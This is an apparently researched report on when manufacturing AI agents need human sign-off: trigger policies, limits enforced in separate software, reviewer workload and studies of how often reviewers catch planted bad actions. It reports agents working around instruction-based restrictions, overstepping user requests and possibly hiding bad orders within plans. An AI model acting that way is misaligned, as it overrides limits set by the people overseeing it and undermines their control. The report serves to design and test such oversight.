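Suppose every 26 weeks the pump plant tests the light curtain guarding one of its presses. The next test is due on Friday and would stop the line for a third of a day, costing $20,000. In two weeks the line will have time to spare and the stop would cost nothing, so the agent postpones the test until then and schedules production in its place.

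A spending limit doesn't stop this because the agent buys nothing, and a precedent trigger doesn't because the agent has moved hundreds of maintenance jobs before.

The expected-loss calculation favours the delay. Suppose 2% of light curtains of this type fail unnoticed each year. After 26 weeks, there is about a 1% chance that this one has stopped working. If an operator reaches into the closing press about once a month, a two-week delay carries roughly a 0.5% chance of injury. At $1 million per injury, the expected loss is $5,000, which is less than the $20,000 gain.

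But the 2% comes from a catalogue. If coolant mist around this press makes the curtain fail ten times as often, the expected loss is nearly $50,000 and the delay is a mistake. The plant would normally discover such a problem through the test the agent has postponed. The calculation also weighs a financial gain for the plant against an injury to the operator, who gains nothing from the delay.

#### Which rules apply

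The legal position is less clear than the practical one. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats detecting worn safety parts as a safety function, so AI that decides when the curtain needs maintenance could be a safety component. The plant's agent is meant to use the line efficiently, but its error could still leave the press in an unsafe state, which is one of the Commission's examples of endangerment. The agent is probably not high-risk, because it is part of the plant's business software rather than the press. A scheduling program that a manufacturer sells as part of the press would be harder to classify, even if it ran as a remote service.

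The advice from CISA and its partner security agencies against letting language models make safety decisions fits this case better. Deciding how long a press can run with an untested light curtain is a safety decision, even if it looks like a calendar change. Their guidance is less helpful on the danger of late maintenance, which is a worse error for a safety device than early maintenance. For their invented example of AI that predicts when a generator needs maintenance, the only risk the agencies list is replacing equipment too early. At a chemical plant, a longer interval between tests might also need a management-of-change review.

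#### How to reserve the decision

None of these rules clearly obliges the pump plant to require sign-off here, but the plant should require it anyway. It can mark every safety device in its maintenance records and have separate software hold any schedule that moves a job on a marked device past its due date until a person approves it. The agent could still move the test from Friday to Thursday without asking. The plant should count the due date from the last completed test, or the agent could keep postponing the test two weeks at a time.

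A maintenance engineer should make the decision, since a production manager with an output target has a reason to approve the delay. The engineer may also find an option the agent missed, such as a ten-minute check of the beam at the shift change, with the full test two weeks later. If nobody answers the request, the test goes ahead on Friday. The plant then loses $20,000 of production, but the press doesn't run past its test date.

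## Combining the triggers into one policy

A plant with several triggers needs a rule for actions that set off some triggers but not others, such as a small order from a new supplier or a large order the plant has placed many times. It can escalate any action that crosses any one threshold, sort actions in a matrix of impact against probability, or give each action a weighted score. Reserved decisions go to a person under all three rules.

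### Four decisions under three rules

Suppose the pump plant's agent proposes four actions in one morning: a routine bearing reorder, a large repeat order for castings, $600 of seals from a supplier the plant has never used, and a two-day move of a pump job to another line. Separate software estimates each action's worst plausible loss, its error probability and its distance from past cases. The plant's limits for these are $20,000, 5% and 3, respectively.

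Under the any-one rule, an action needs sign-off if it exceeds any of the three limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar formula, in which an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds its budget.

For the matrix, the plant calls a loss low if it is under $5,000, medium up to $20,000 and high above that. It calls an error probability low if it is under 2%, medium up to 5% and high above that. An action needs sign-off if its loss and error probability are both at least medium.

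An action scores 0 points for each measure below a quarter of its limit, 1 point up to half, 2 points up to the limit and 3 points above it. An action with 5 or more points in total needs sign-off. All three measures have equal weight here, but a plant could count some of them double.

| Action | Loss | Error probability | Distance | Any-one rule | Matrix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder | $4,000 | 1% | 0.6 | Proceed | Proceed | 0: proceed |
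| Large repeat order | $30,000 | 1% | 0.9 | Escalate | Proceed | 4: proceed |
| Seals from unknown supplier | $600 | 4% | 6.0 | Escalate | Proceed | 5: escalate |
| Schedule change | $16,000 | 4% | 2.4 | Proceed | Escalate | 6: escalate |

The schedule change reaches 80% of every limit but exceeds none, so the any-one rule lets it through, even though its expected loss of $640 is the highest of the four. If a review costs $300, catches 80% of wrong actions and never blocks a sound one, it is worthwhile when the expected loss is above $375. The any-one rule therefore skips a worthwhile review of the schedule change and sends a buyer the castings order, whose expected loss is only $300. The rule also escalates more sound actions as triggers are added. If three triggers each hold 5% of sound actions for review, independently of one another, together they hold about 14%.

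The matrix gets both of those right but lets the seals through because it doesn't account for novelty. Their expected loss is $24, but the plant has no records for this supplier, so the 4% comes from other suppliers, and a leaking seal could ruin a pump worth far more than $600. The bands also create odd results at their edges. An action with a potential loss of $4,900 and a 5% error probability proceeds, while one with a potential loss of $5,000 and a 2% error probability needs sign-off, although its expected loss is less than half as large. Multiplying the potential loss by the error probability avoids this.

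The score flags both the seals and the schedule change, but a low value on one measure can offset a high value on another. A familiar action with a 1% chance of error and a possible loss of $10 million scores 3 and proceeds without sign-off. If the plant doubled the points for loss, that action would need sign-off, but so would the castings order.

A plant can do better by using expected loss for actions with good records, a separate precedent trigger for those without, and a high limit on impact, perhaps $100,000, that applies whatever the probability. This combination holds the seals, the schedule change and the $10 million action for sign-off, and lets the other two proceed. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) proposes a similar hybrid, which sends a request to a person if either a combined risk score or the model's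 uncertainty is too high. However, the same language model calculates the risk score and rates its own uncertainty, so a single misreading could make both too low.

### Evidence from hospital warning scores

Hospitals have more experience than factories with rules that combine several triggers. Under the National Early Warning Score, nurses score each vital sign, such as heart rate or blood pressure, from 0 to 3 and add up the scores. According to *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025), hospitals widely escalate care when the total reaches 5 or any single sign scores 3. The second condition covers patients who have one very abnormal sign but a total below 5.

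Hospital staff seem to worry more about one extreme reading than about several milder ones that add up to the same total. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) examined almost 36,000 sets of readings taken on evenings, nights and weekends in a British respiratory unit. When the total was 4, staff called for an urgent medical review in 4.7% of cases where one sign scored 3, but in only 0.7% where none did. These rates reflect staff judgement and don't show which patients needed help.

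About 15% of the urgent reviews concerned patients whose total was below 5. A plant should likewise let a buyer or machine operator stop an action that crossed no threshold, because they may have information the software lacks.

The choice of bands also matters. Baeyens and colleagues compared the standard score with one adapted to frail older patients, which uses different bands and also scores pain. At a total of 5, about 50% of the adapted score's alerts were followed by a deterioration within 12 hours, against 37% for the standard score. A factory that copies another plant's scoring table could likewise get less reliable alerts, since a two-day delay that is trivial at one plant may be ruinous at another.

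### Proceed, pause and escalate

All three rules so far have only two results. Dijam Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, proposes three zones:

- **Proceed:** the agent acts alone on low-risk actions that match patterns it has often carried out successfully, such as reordering parts within set limits.
- **Pause:** for moderate risk or moderate novelty, the agent keeps collecting data, records its reasoning and waits briefly for a quick confirmation.
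- **Escalate:** for high risk or high novelty, a person reviews the action before the agent executes anything.

Panigrahi is co-founder and chief operating officer of Grid Raster, which sells software to manufacturers. He proposes the zones as a design and gives no test results. At the pump plant, the reorder would proceed, the schedule change would pause and the seals would go to a full review. The castings order could fall in any zone, depending on whether "risk" means the possible loss or the expected loss.

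A pause still requires sign-off, so it does not reduce the number of requests. It can make each request quicker to answer, because the planner confirms a single point instead of reviewing the whole plan. Pausing is most useful when the agent can use the time to get more information. For instance, before moving the pump job, the agent could check whether the other line has a certified operator on Thursday, then either ask the planner a narrower question or drop the idea.

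### Frameworks from the World Economic Forum and Singapore

A rule for combining triggers also needs a written record of which actions it covers and who approves them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, provides a template called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one agent system in one workflow, so a plant that used the same software for purchasing and scheduling would need two profiles.

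The profile divides actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. At the pump plant, routine reorders might be permitted, purchases from the second supplier conditional, and changes to a supplier's bank details prohibited. Only conditional actions need a validation threshold.

A register then lists the "consequential events", which significantly affect matters such as money, safety or the company's legal position. For each event, the company records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check applies, who approves it and where the request goes next. An entry for the second supplier might note that a purchase becomes hard to cancel once the supplier starts work, that orders above $20,000 need the purchasing manager's approval, and that unresolved cases go to the plant manager. The check can be a fixed software rule instead of a person's approval.

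Before the company expands an agent's authority, it must have new sign-offs and evidence that meets criteria it set in advance. The evidence can include accuracy figures or a comparison with human performance, and it must apply to the exact version in use. The profile also limits an agent acting at another's request to the permissions both agents hold, so a scheduling agent with no right to buy parts cannot buy them through the purchasing agent.

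Singapore's government takes a similar approach in version 1.5 of its voluntary guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA is the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It suggests requiring human approval for:

- high-stakes actions, such as those that could create legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
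- actions that a user has chosen to approve personally, such as purchases above a certain amount

These amount to an any-one rule, which again misses actions that are slightly unusual on every measure. IMDA also adapts the form of approval to the decision. A reviewer might accept or reject a small request, edit a complicated plan before the agent carries it out, or give written reasons for a high-risk decision.

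The framework's closest parallel to a factory policy is a case from Dayos, a company that automates business software. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers.

| Share of requests | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | The agent, once the employee who asked has confirmed; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
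| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | The agent diagnoses the fault, and an engineer must approve the repair |
| 10% | Security changes | People only |

The top tier is stricter than a reserved decision because the agent may not even propose a change. Dayos reports that the system saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rates. The system sorts requests by type, which is simple but can miss an unusual request that needs more care than others of its type, such as a password reset for someone who can approve payments.

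### Choosing the numbers

None of these designs gives a method for choosing the numbers. Panigrahi sets no boundaries between his zones. The World Economic Forum asks companies to set thresholds for each level of risk but doesn't explain how. IMDA's delivery route is only an illustration, and the framework doesn't explain why twice the median is a better limit than three times.

The expected-loss rule fills part of this gap. Shaikh derives a related rule for an agent that can hand a job to a stronger model. This rule also includes the cost of the remaining work, so the agent should hand over a doubtful job sooner when much of the work remains.

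A plant that instead starts from the number of reviews its buyers have time for must divide those reviews among its triggers. *LEASH* (2026) shows how to do this for an agent that passes difficult computer tasks to a stronger one. It checks each task at the start and again during the work, and sets both thresholds from uncertainty scores on past tasks. If the plant wants to escalate a share e of all actions, and the first check takes a share s, the second check should take this share of the rest:

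(e − s) / (1 − s)

Suppose the pump plant's agent proposes 500 actions a day and buyers can review 50, or 10%. If the precedent trigger holds 30 actions, or 6%, a second check on expected loss should hold 20 of the other 470, or about 4.3%. The plant would sort past actions by expected loss and set the threshold where the top 4.3% begins.

This method matches the work to the staff but doesn't account for the cost of mistakes. If the resulting threshold is an expected loss of $2,000, but a review pays for itself above $375, the plant is letting through actions between those amounts that should be reviewed. It then needs more reviewers or an agent with less authority. The plant also has to find out how many requests a person can judge well before it can trust the figure of 50.

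### Who owns the thresholds

Panigrahi argues that operations managers should own the thresholds, with support from IT and the software supplier. Software suppliers want settings that work for many customers, and IT departments care most about security and keeping systems running. Neither knows what an hour's delay or a missed escalation costs on a particular line. He sees setting a threshold as more like setting a manufacturing tolerance than configuring software.

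This is persuasive about knowledge but less so about incentives. As with the light-curtain test, a manager with an output target has a reason to allow too much. In Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, Microsoft's Dayan Rodriguez favours sharing the work among operations, engineering, business leaders and IT, because each understands a different part of the risk. For example, an engineer may recognise that a technically plausible change would be unsafe. The article adds that each decision area still needs one named business owner.

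The World Economic Forum's profile offers a workable compromise in which one person owns the agent's use and results and another is accountable for its risks. Both must approve the agent's initial authority, and the company decides in advance who settles their disagreements. At the pump plant, the operations manager could propose the $20,000 limit, the finance controller could approve it, and IT could enter it in the software, so that nobody could raise it alone. The supplier can explain what the software can measure but should not have a login that can change the limit.

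### Widening and withdrawing authority

A plant should widen an agent's authority one class of decision at a time. Rich Campagna of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, told Manufacturing Today that most customers first let agents recommend security policies and have a person check each one. They may later drop the check for one class of decision and keep it for others. In a factory, a good record on bearing reorders doesn't justify letting the agent choose substitute parts without sign-off.

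The size of the order matters too. If the plant wants to raise the limit on reorders from $20,000 to $40,000, hundreds of sound orders below $20,000 are weak evidence that the agent can handle larger ones, which may involve other materials and suppliers. Orders between the two limits are better evidence, and buyers already review them. For each one, the plant can record what the agent proposed, what the buyer changed and how the order turned out. It should raise the limit only after enough of the agent's original proposals have proved sound, since some orders may have turned out well because a buyer corrected them.

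Withdrawing autonomy should be quicker and should not depend on a meeting. Suppose the plant audits the agent's reorders in batches of 20 and restores sign-off for all reorders if two or more in a batch are wrong. An agent with a 1% error rate would trigger this rule in 1.7% of batches, and one whose error rate had risen to 10% would trigger it in 61%. The rule would therefore often miss the increase in a single batch, but would probably catch it within two or three.

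Some changes justify withdrawal before any order goes wrong. IMDA's triggers for a review include a new model, new tools, a shift in business conditions, a fall in performance and new legal requirements. Small changes to the agent's instructions can get a lighter review. The World Economic Forum advises the plant to remove a retired agent's credentials and reassign its work, so that a forgotten agent doesn't keep placing orders.

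### When nobody answers

IMDA advises companies to deny an action by default when they cannot reach the approver or when no approval policy covers the action. This works for the $600 of seals, which can probably wait until Monday. It works much less well for the original bearing shortage, because if nobody approves the order from the second supplier, the pump line stops for seven days at a cost of $420,000.

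If the default were instead to approve the order when time runs out, the threshold would only delay it. An agent could then place any order over a long weekend without sign-off.

A plant can avoid most of these cases by working backwards from the last moment when approval would still help. The bearings last eight working days. If the second supplier needs three days to deliver, the plant must place the order by the end of day five. A request made on day one could spend a day each with the buyer, a deputy and the plant manager, with two days to spare. A fixed four-hour limit for every request would be needlessly short here and far too long when a lorry is waiting at the gate.

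For the cases that remain, a person can approve a fallback in advance. The plant might let the agent place up to two emergency orders of 300 bearings each if nobody has answered by day five. This would cost $8,400 and keep the line running for two more days. The fallback should be cheap or easy to reverse, and have a fixed maximum so that the agent cannot buy the full amount by repeating it.

Conditions can also change while an order awaits approval. The Hitchhiker's Guide describes agents that request approval by email or chat and resume work when the answer arrives. By then the delayed bearings may have turned up, or the price may have risen. The software should recheck the stock and price before it executes the order, and ask for new approval if either has changed much.

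### Enforcing the limit outside the agent

The easiest way to impose a limit is to write it into the agent's instructions, such as "Ask a buyer before spending more than $20,000." The agent will often comply, but nothing prevents it from placing the order anyway. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that safety reminders in the instructions reduced unsafe behaviour in most of the 12 models tested, but concluded that reminders cannot replace controls on permissions and monitoring. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models worked around restrictions.

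How readily an agent asks for help also depends on the model, as the hotel-booking tests showed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could not predict these differences from a model's size or design, but the models they tested made near-optimal choices when given time to reason and the costs of errors and reviews. Good instructions are therefore worth writing because they let the agent flag uncertain cases that no threshold covers, but they should supplement the limit, not replace it.

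IMDA therefore prefers fixed rules in the surrounding software, especially for higher-risk actions. One of its cases comes from Terminal 3, a data-privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorization that includes a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Separate secure hardware then checks every action against the authorization, and blocks and records anything outside it. The agent cannot raise the ceiling, regardless of its instructions or any message from an attacker. A factory could use the same arrangement for a week's purchases, but send any order above the ceiling to a buyer.

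At the pump plant, the purchasing software should hold the order, and the agent's account should not have permission to release it or change the limit. The approval should apply only to the supplier, quantity and price that the buyer saw. Otherwise the agent could get approval for 2,100 bearings and then order 4,000.

The plant also has to block other ways for the agent to make a purchase without sign-off. If the agent can email suppliers, it could agree to a purchase without creating a requisition, and the supplier might start work based on the email. The plant can require a person to approve any email that accepts an offer, or tell suppliers in writing that only a numbered purchase order binds the company. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before an agent goes live, so the plant should have the agent try to place a $25,000 order through every system it can reach and confirm that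 each attempt is stopped.

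## How many requests a person can judge

A limit of 50 reviews a day at the pump plant only makes sense if the buyers judge each request. Judging the emergency bearing order means checking that the line will run short, that the second supplier's bearing fits the pump and that no cheaper remedy exists. A buyer can also approve the order with one click without checking any of this, and the software records the same sign-off either way. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the network-equipment company Extreme Networks warns that approval can become "more of a click than a considered choice".

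A plant can't tell a careful buyer from a careless one by the approval rate. Suppose 1,000 requests include 10 wrong orders. A buyer who refuses exactly those 10 and a buyer who refuses 10 at random both approve 99% of requests, but the second will most likely stop none of the wrong orders. Review time is more informative, since nobody can do a 20-minute check in ten seconds. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that a bank should lose the right to claim a given level of human approval if its logs show reflexive acceptance.

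### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it as much as the evidence warrants. A buyer might approve a wrong order because the agent recommended it, or overlook a shortage because the agent didn't mention it. Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention during a long watch for something rare. Unlike loss of vigilance, automation bias can affect even a rested reviewer on the first request of the morning.

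Reviewers may not notice either problem in themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty work that looked correct. They were often highly confident even when they missed the faults. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a fault but misread it. Buyers' confidence is therefore a poor measure of how many wrong orders they stop.

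### From a threshold to a workload

Suppose a buyer receives 500 requests a month under a given threshold, and each takes 20 minutes to judge. Judging them all would take about 167 hours, which is a full-time job in a month of 21 eight-hour days (168 hours).

Even a full-time buyer would fall behind, because requests don't arrive neatly every 20 minutes. If they arrive at random and each review takes t minutes, the average wait before a review starts is:

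(t / 2) × n / (N − n)

Here n is the number of requests a month, and N is the most the buyer could judge without a break, which is 504.

| Requests a month | Share of the buyer's time | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 400 | 79% | 38 minutes |
| 450 | 89% | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 480 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 500 | 99% | 20 hours 50 minutes |

These are long-run averages. The last 20 requests add more than two working days to the wait, which is long enough for a shortage to stop the line.

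The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, but one event can set off many. If a port strike delays 24 orders and all the requests arrive at 9 a.m., the buyer won't start on the last one until 4:40 p.m., even without a lunch break. To finish by 11 a.m., the buyer would have to average five minutes per request. A monthly report would show nothing unusual because 24 requests is a normal day's load.

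One remedy is to leave some of the reviewer's time free. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) cites research suggesting that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the time available. By that standard, one buyer can judge about 400 requests a month, or 19 a day. To handle its 50 requests a day, the pump plant would need 2.6 buyers with no other work.

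### Alarms at Milford Haven

Oil refineries and chemical plants have the longest industrial record of this problem, because their control rooms depend on operators responding to alarms. Unlike an unanswered alarm, which lets a fault develop, an unanswered sign-off request holds an action back. But alarms and requests both compete for a few people's attention and tend to arrive in bursts when something goes wrong.

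On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel but couldn't get out because a valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, and the important warnings were lost among the rest.

Reising and Montgomery report a later estimate, based on videos of operators training in simulators, that responding to an alarm takes about 49 seconds. At that pace, the 275 alarms would have kept both operators busy for nearly two hours.

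The number of alarms was only one cause. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also lists poor maintenance, an unassessed modification, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control-room screens gave no overview of the process, so the operators might have struggled to find the fault even with fewer alarms. A buyer who sees 24 delayed orders as 24 separate requests has a similar difficulty, because no single request shows that the delays share a cause.

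### Limits on alarm rates

In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. Under its limits, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation is very likely to be acceptable, while more than ten in that time is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should get no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes. The guide's fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

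The American standard ISA-18.2 has similar limits. According to Emerson's *Make some alarming moves*, it treats two alarms every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* draws on both documents to define an alarm flood. A flood begins at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five.

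Plants have found the normal limit much easier to meet than the upset limit. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. About a third averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, and about a quarter averaged between one and two. But only two came close to the limit for upsets, and those two may have had no serious upset during the study. Twenty-four consoles had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. The companies acknowledged that their better consoles were overrepresented, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. The figures are also more than 20 years old.

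The plants that improved did so mostly by removing alarms that were useless to operators. One site cut its average alarm rate by nearly 40% after reviewing its most frequent alarms, many of which were duplicates or reported harmless changes of status. Another reviewed all its alarms and then checked the most frequent ones every month. By the third year it had about 6% of its original alarms, even though it had added equipment. The companies chose to share these successes, but a factory can easily copy the method by ranking its threshold rules by the number of requests each one generates. Measuring alone may not help. In the same study, consoles whose staff monitored the average alarm rate more often had higher rates.

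Priority labels can lose their meaning too. In a thesis on one company's alarms, Hills found that the share marked high priority averaged five to six times the standard's limit. If the pump plant marks most requests as urgent, its buyers can't tell from the label which one will stop the line tomorrow if left unanswered.

Operators can also acknowledge an alarm without acting on it. In Emerson's example of a typical control room, operators acknowledged all eight new alarms in 20 minutes but acted on only two. Emerson sells control systems, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but people could also approve an agent's requests without reviewing them, and a sign-off log might not show it.

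### How much credit an operator gets

In layer-of-protection analysis, chemical engineers multiply the expected frequency of a dangerous fault by the probability that each safeguard fails, to estimate how often an accident will happen. They typically give an operator's response to an alarm a failure probability of about 0.1. If a fault would otherwise overfill a tank once every 10 years, the operator's response reduces that to once every 100 years, but only to once every 20 years if the operator actually fails half the time.

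The 0.1 failure probability applies only if the alarm is independent of the equipment whose failure caused the problem and of the other safeguards. The operator must have enough time to act and must know from training and written procedures what to do. The plant must also test the alarm and keep the number of competing alarms manageable. Digital Refining's *Demystifying alarm management standards* warns that some plants assume an unrealistic failure probability, especially where alarm rates exceed the manageable maximum.

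For sign-off, a failure probability of 0.1 would mean a catch rate of 90%. A typical sign-off doesn't meet the conditions for assuming a rate that high. The buyer often reads the agent's own account of why an order is necessary, so if the agent has misread the stock records, its explanation contains the same mistake. The buyer also has to work out whether anything is wrong, which is harder than following an operator's procedure that might name the valve to close.

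A second approver may help less if they can see that the first has already approved. If two buyers each miss half of the wrong orders and judge independently, only a quarter of the wrong orders get past both. But if the second buyer relaxes on seeing the first one's approval, the pair may do little better than one buyer alone.

### People approving the actions of AI agents

Most of the data on how people handle agents' requests comes from programming, where agents ask permission to run commands or change files. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the concentration of agent use in that field. Programmers often get dozens of quick requests in a session, many of them trivial, so their habits may not carry over to buyers who get 19 a day.

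Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve nearly all of its permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an approval rate of 93% as of March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% in August. Most of those requests were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of its permission requests, so they do push back on some kinds of proposal. However, they may have rejected plans just because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans.

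According to Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions approve all the agent's actions in advance in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in over 40%. Anthropic attributes the increase to growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. Both could be true, since experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to be moving from approving each action beforehand to watching the agent work.

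*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. A few reports involved both.

#### Experiments with planted actions

Approval records can't show how many wrong actions reviewers stop, because nobody knows which actions were wrong. Experimenters can measure this by planting wrong actions. Anthropic's study used 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. They stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, with the rate falling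 from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so a buyer who must answer for an order may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated check that stopped 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is too far below the 90% implied by a failure probability of 0.1 for a plant to assume the higher figure without measuring.

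Two smaller experiments went beyond programming. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, some involving procurement. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Some volunteers saw a conventional request with a short description, and others saw a display that also explained the action's consequences.

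| Experiment | Wrong actions | Share that reviewers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission requests | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional request | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, display of consequences | 6 of 12 | 76% |

Reviewers stopped a far smaller share of wrong actions in the experiment where such actions were rare. This is consistent with a loss of vigilance, but the tasks differed too much to prove that rarity was the reason. A factory whose agent errs in 1% of its orders is closer to Anthropic's conditions than to those of the other experiments. Some of Yan's participants may also have approved an extra action because they liked the idea. Among those asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that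 the user was travelling.

### Fewer requests

Sending people fewer requests saves time, but there is little evidence that they judge the remaining ones better. Anthropic's testers did worse late in a session, which suggests that shorter sessions would help. Yet they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so the number of requests can't be the whole problem.

Yan directly tested the effect of fewer requests. One group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But the share of unwanted actions the group stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed each action individually. The rules let through only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, and participants personally approved the other 133.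 Perhaps having set the rules made them less wary. Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, which makes the comparison imperfect, and 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone.

Software companies increasingly have a second AI system check the agent's actions first. OpenAI reports that sessions with its version stop for human approval about 200 times less often. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the equivalent in the programming tool Cursor interrupts the user in about 7% of chats. These figures measure interruptions, not how well people judge the remaining requests. Anthropic's 89% is better evidence for the check itself, but no human reviews a dangerous action that the check passes.

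A plant could also combine related requests, so that the buyer facing 24 orders delayed by one port strike reviews a single recovery plan showing the total cost and the most important orders. The gap between Anthropic's 39% and 3% rejection rates is some evidence that people engage more with a plan than with its individual steps. The plan should still list any order that would need sign-off on its own, or the agent could bury a bad purchase among 23 good ones.

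### Better displays

Hossain and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for a remedy. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a conventional approval request doesn't reveal the problem. The improved display repeats the user's restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states that the file contains raw invoice data. It takes these facts from a separate record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's explanation.

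Volunteers approved 55% of the wrong actions with the conventional request and 24% with the improved display. The improved display raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33, which at 500 requests a month would add less than two and a half hours. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. A plain list of the same facts in time order reduced wrong approvals to 32.5%, and the further gain from organising them was small enough to be chance.

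The volunteers also refused more sound requests, 14% instead of 8%. If 5 of the pump plant's 500 monthly requests were wrong and these rates held, the better display would stop about 1.5 more wrong actions a month and block about 29 more sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the losses from each kind of error. The volunteers may have refused so many sound requests because half the requests they saw were wrong, so a plant should measure both rates before it changes all its screens.

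Displays can also mislead reviewers. The separate monitoring software that supplied the facts detected 89% of violations in a test without volunteers, and a reviewer can't see a problem that the software misses. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

A useful screen for the emergency bearing order would show the stock, the date the line will stop and the price difference from the usual supplier, all taken directly from the plant's records. It should also show earlier steps that change the meaning of the order, such as the agent's cancellation of the delayed delivery yesterday. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone, which here would mean showing the supplier's cancellation deadline.

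### Rotation and planted test cases

Rotating reviewers addresses loss of vigilance but not automation bias. If the decline in Anthropic's test was entirely due to tiredness, replacing reviewers after 50 requests would raise the catch rate from about 5% back to 17% at best. It is also unclear when a buyer's attention would start to fade, because 50 requests at 20 minutes each take two working days. Rotation can also remove useful knowledge, since a buyer who has dealt with a supplier for years may recognise a strange quotation that a fresh reviewer would accept. Having the same buyer alternate between reviews and other purchasing work would keep that knowledge.

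Planted test cases are useful even if they don't make anyone more attentive, because they measure the catch rate needed for the expected-loss rule. The factory would occasionally add a wrong order to the queue and record whether the buyer stopped it. Its software must cancel the order even if the buyer approves it, just as Anthropic's testers never ran the dangerous command.

If a buyer catches around 80% of planted orders, the plant needs about 60 of them to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, which takes six months at ten a month among 500 real requests. The planted orders should resemble the agent's real mistakes, such as a substitute bearing with the wrong load rating, because a buyer who notices an order for a million bearings may still miss a wrong part number.

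## Whether human judgement improves the decision

A validation threshold makes sense only if people decide the cases it holds for review better than the software would. That depends on more than the catch rate, because reviewers can also cut or refuse sound orders. The best evidence on the combined effect comes from studies of companies whose staff can override software by changing or rejecting its decisions. The studies cover orders, forecasts and prices, and most of the companies are retailers.

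### How often people override needlessly

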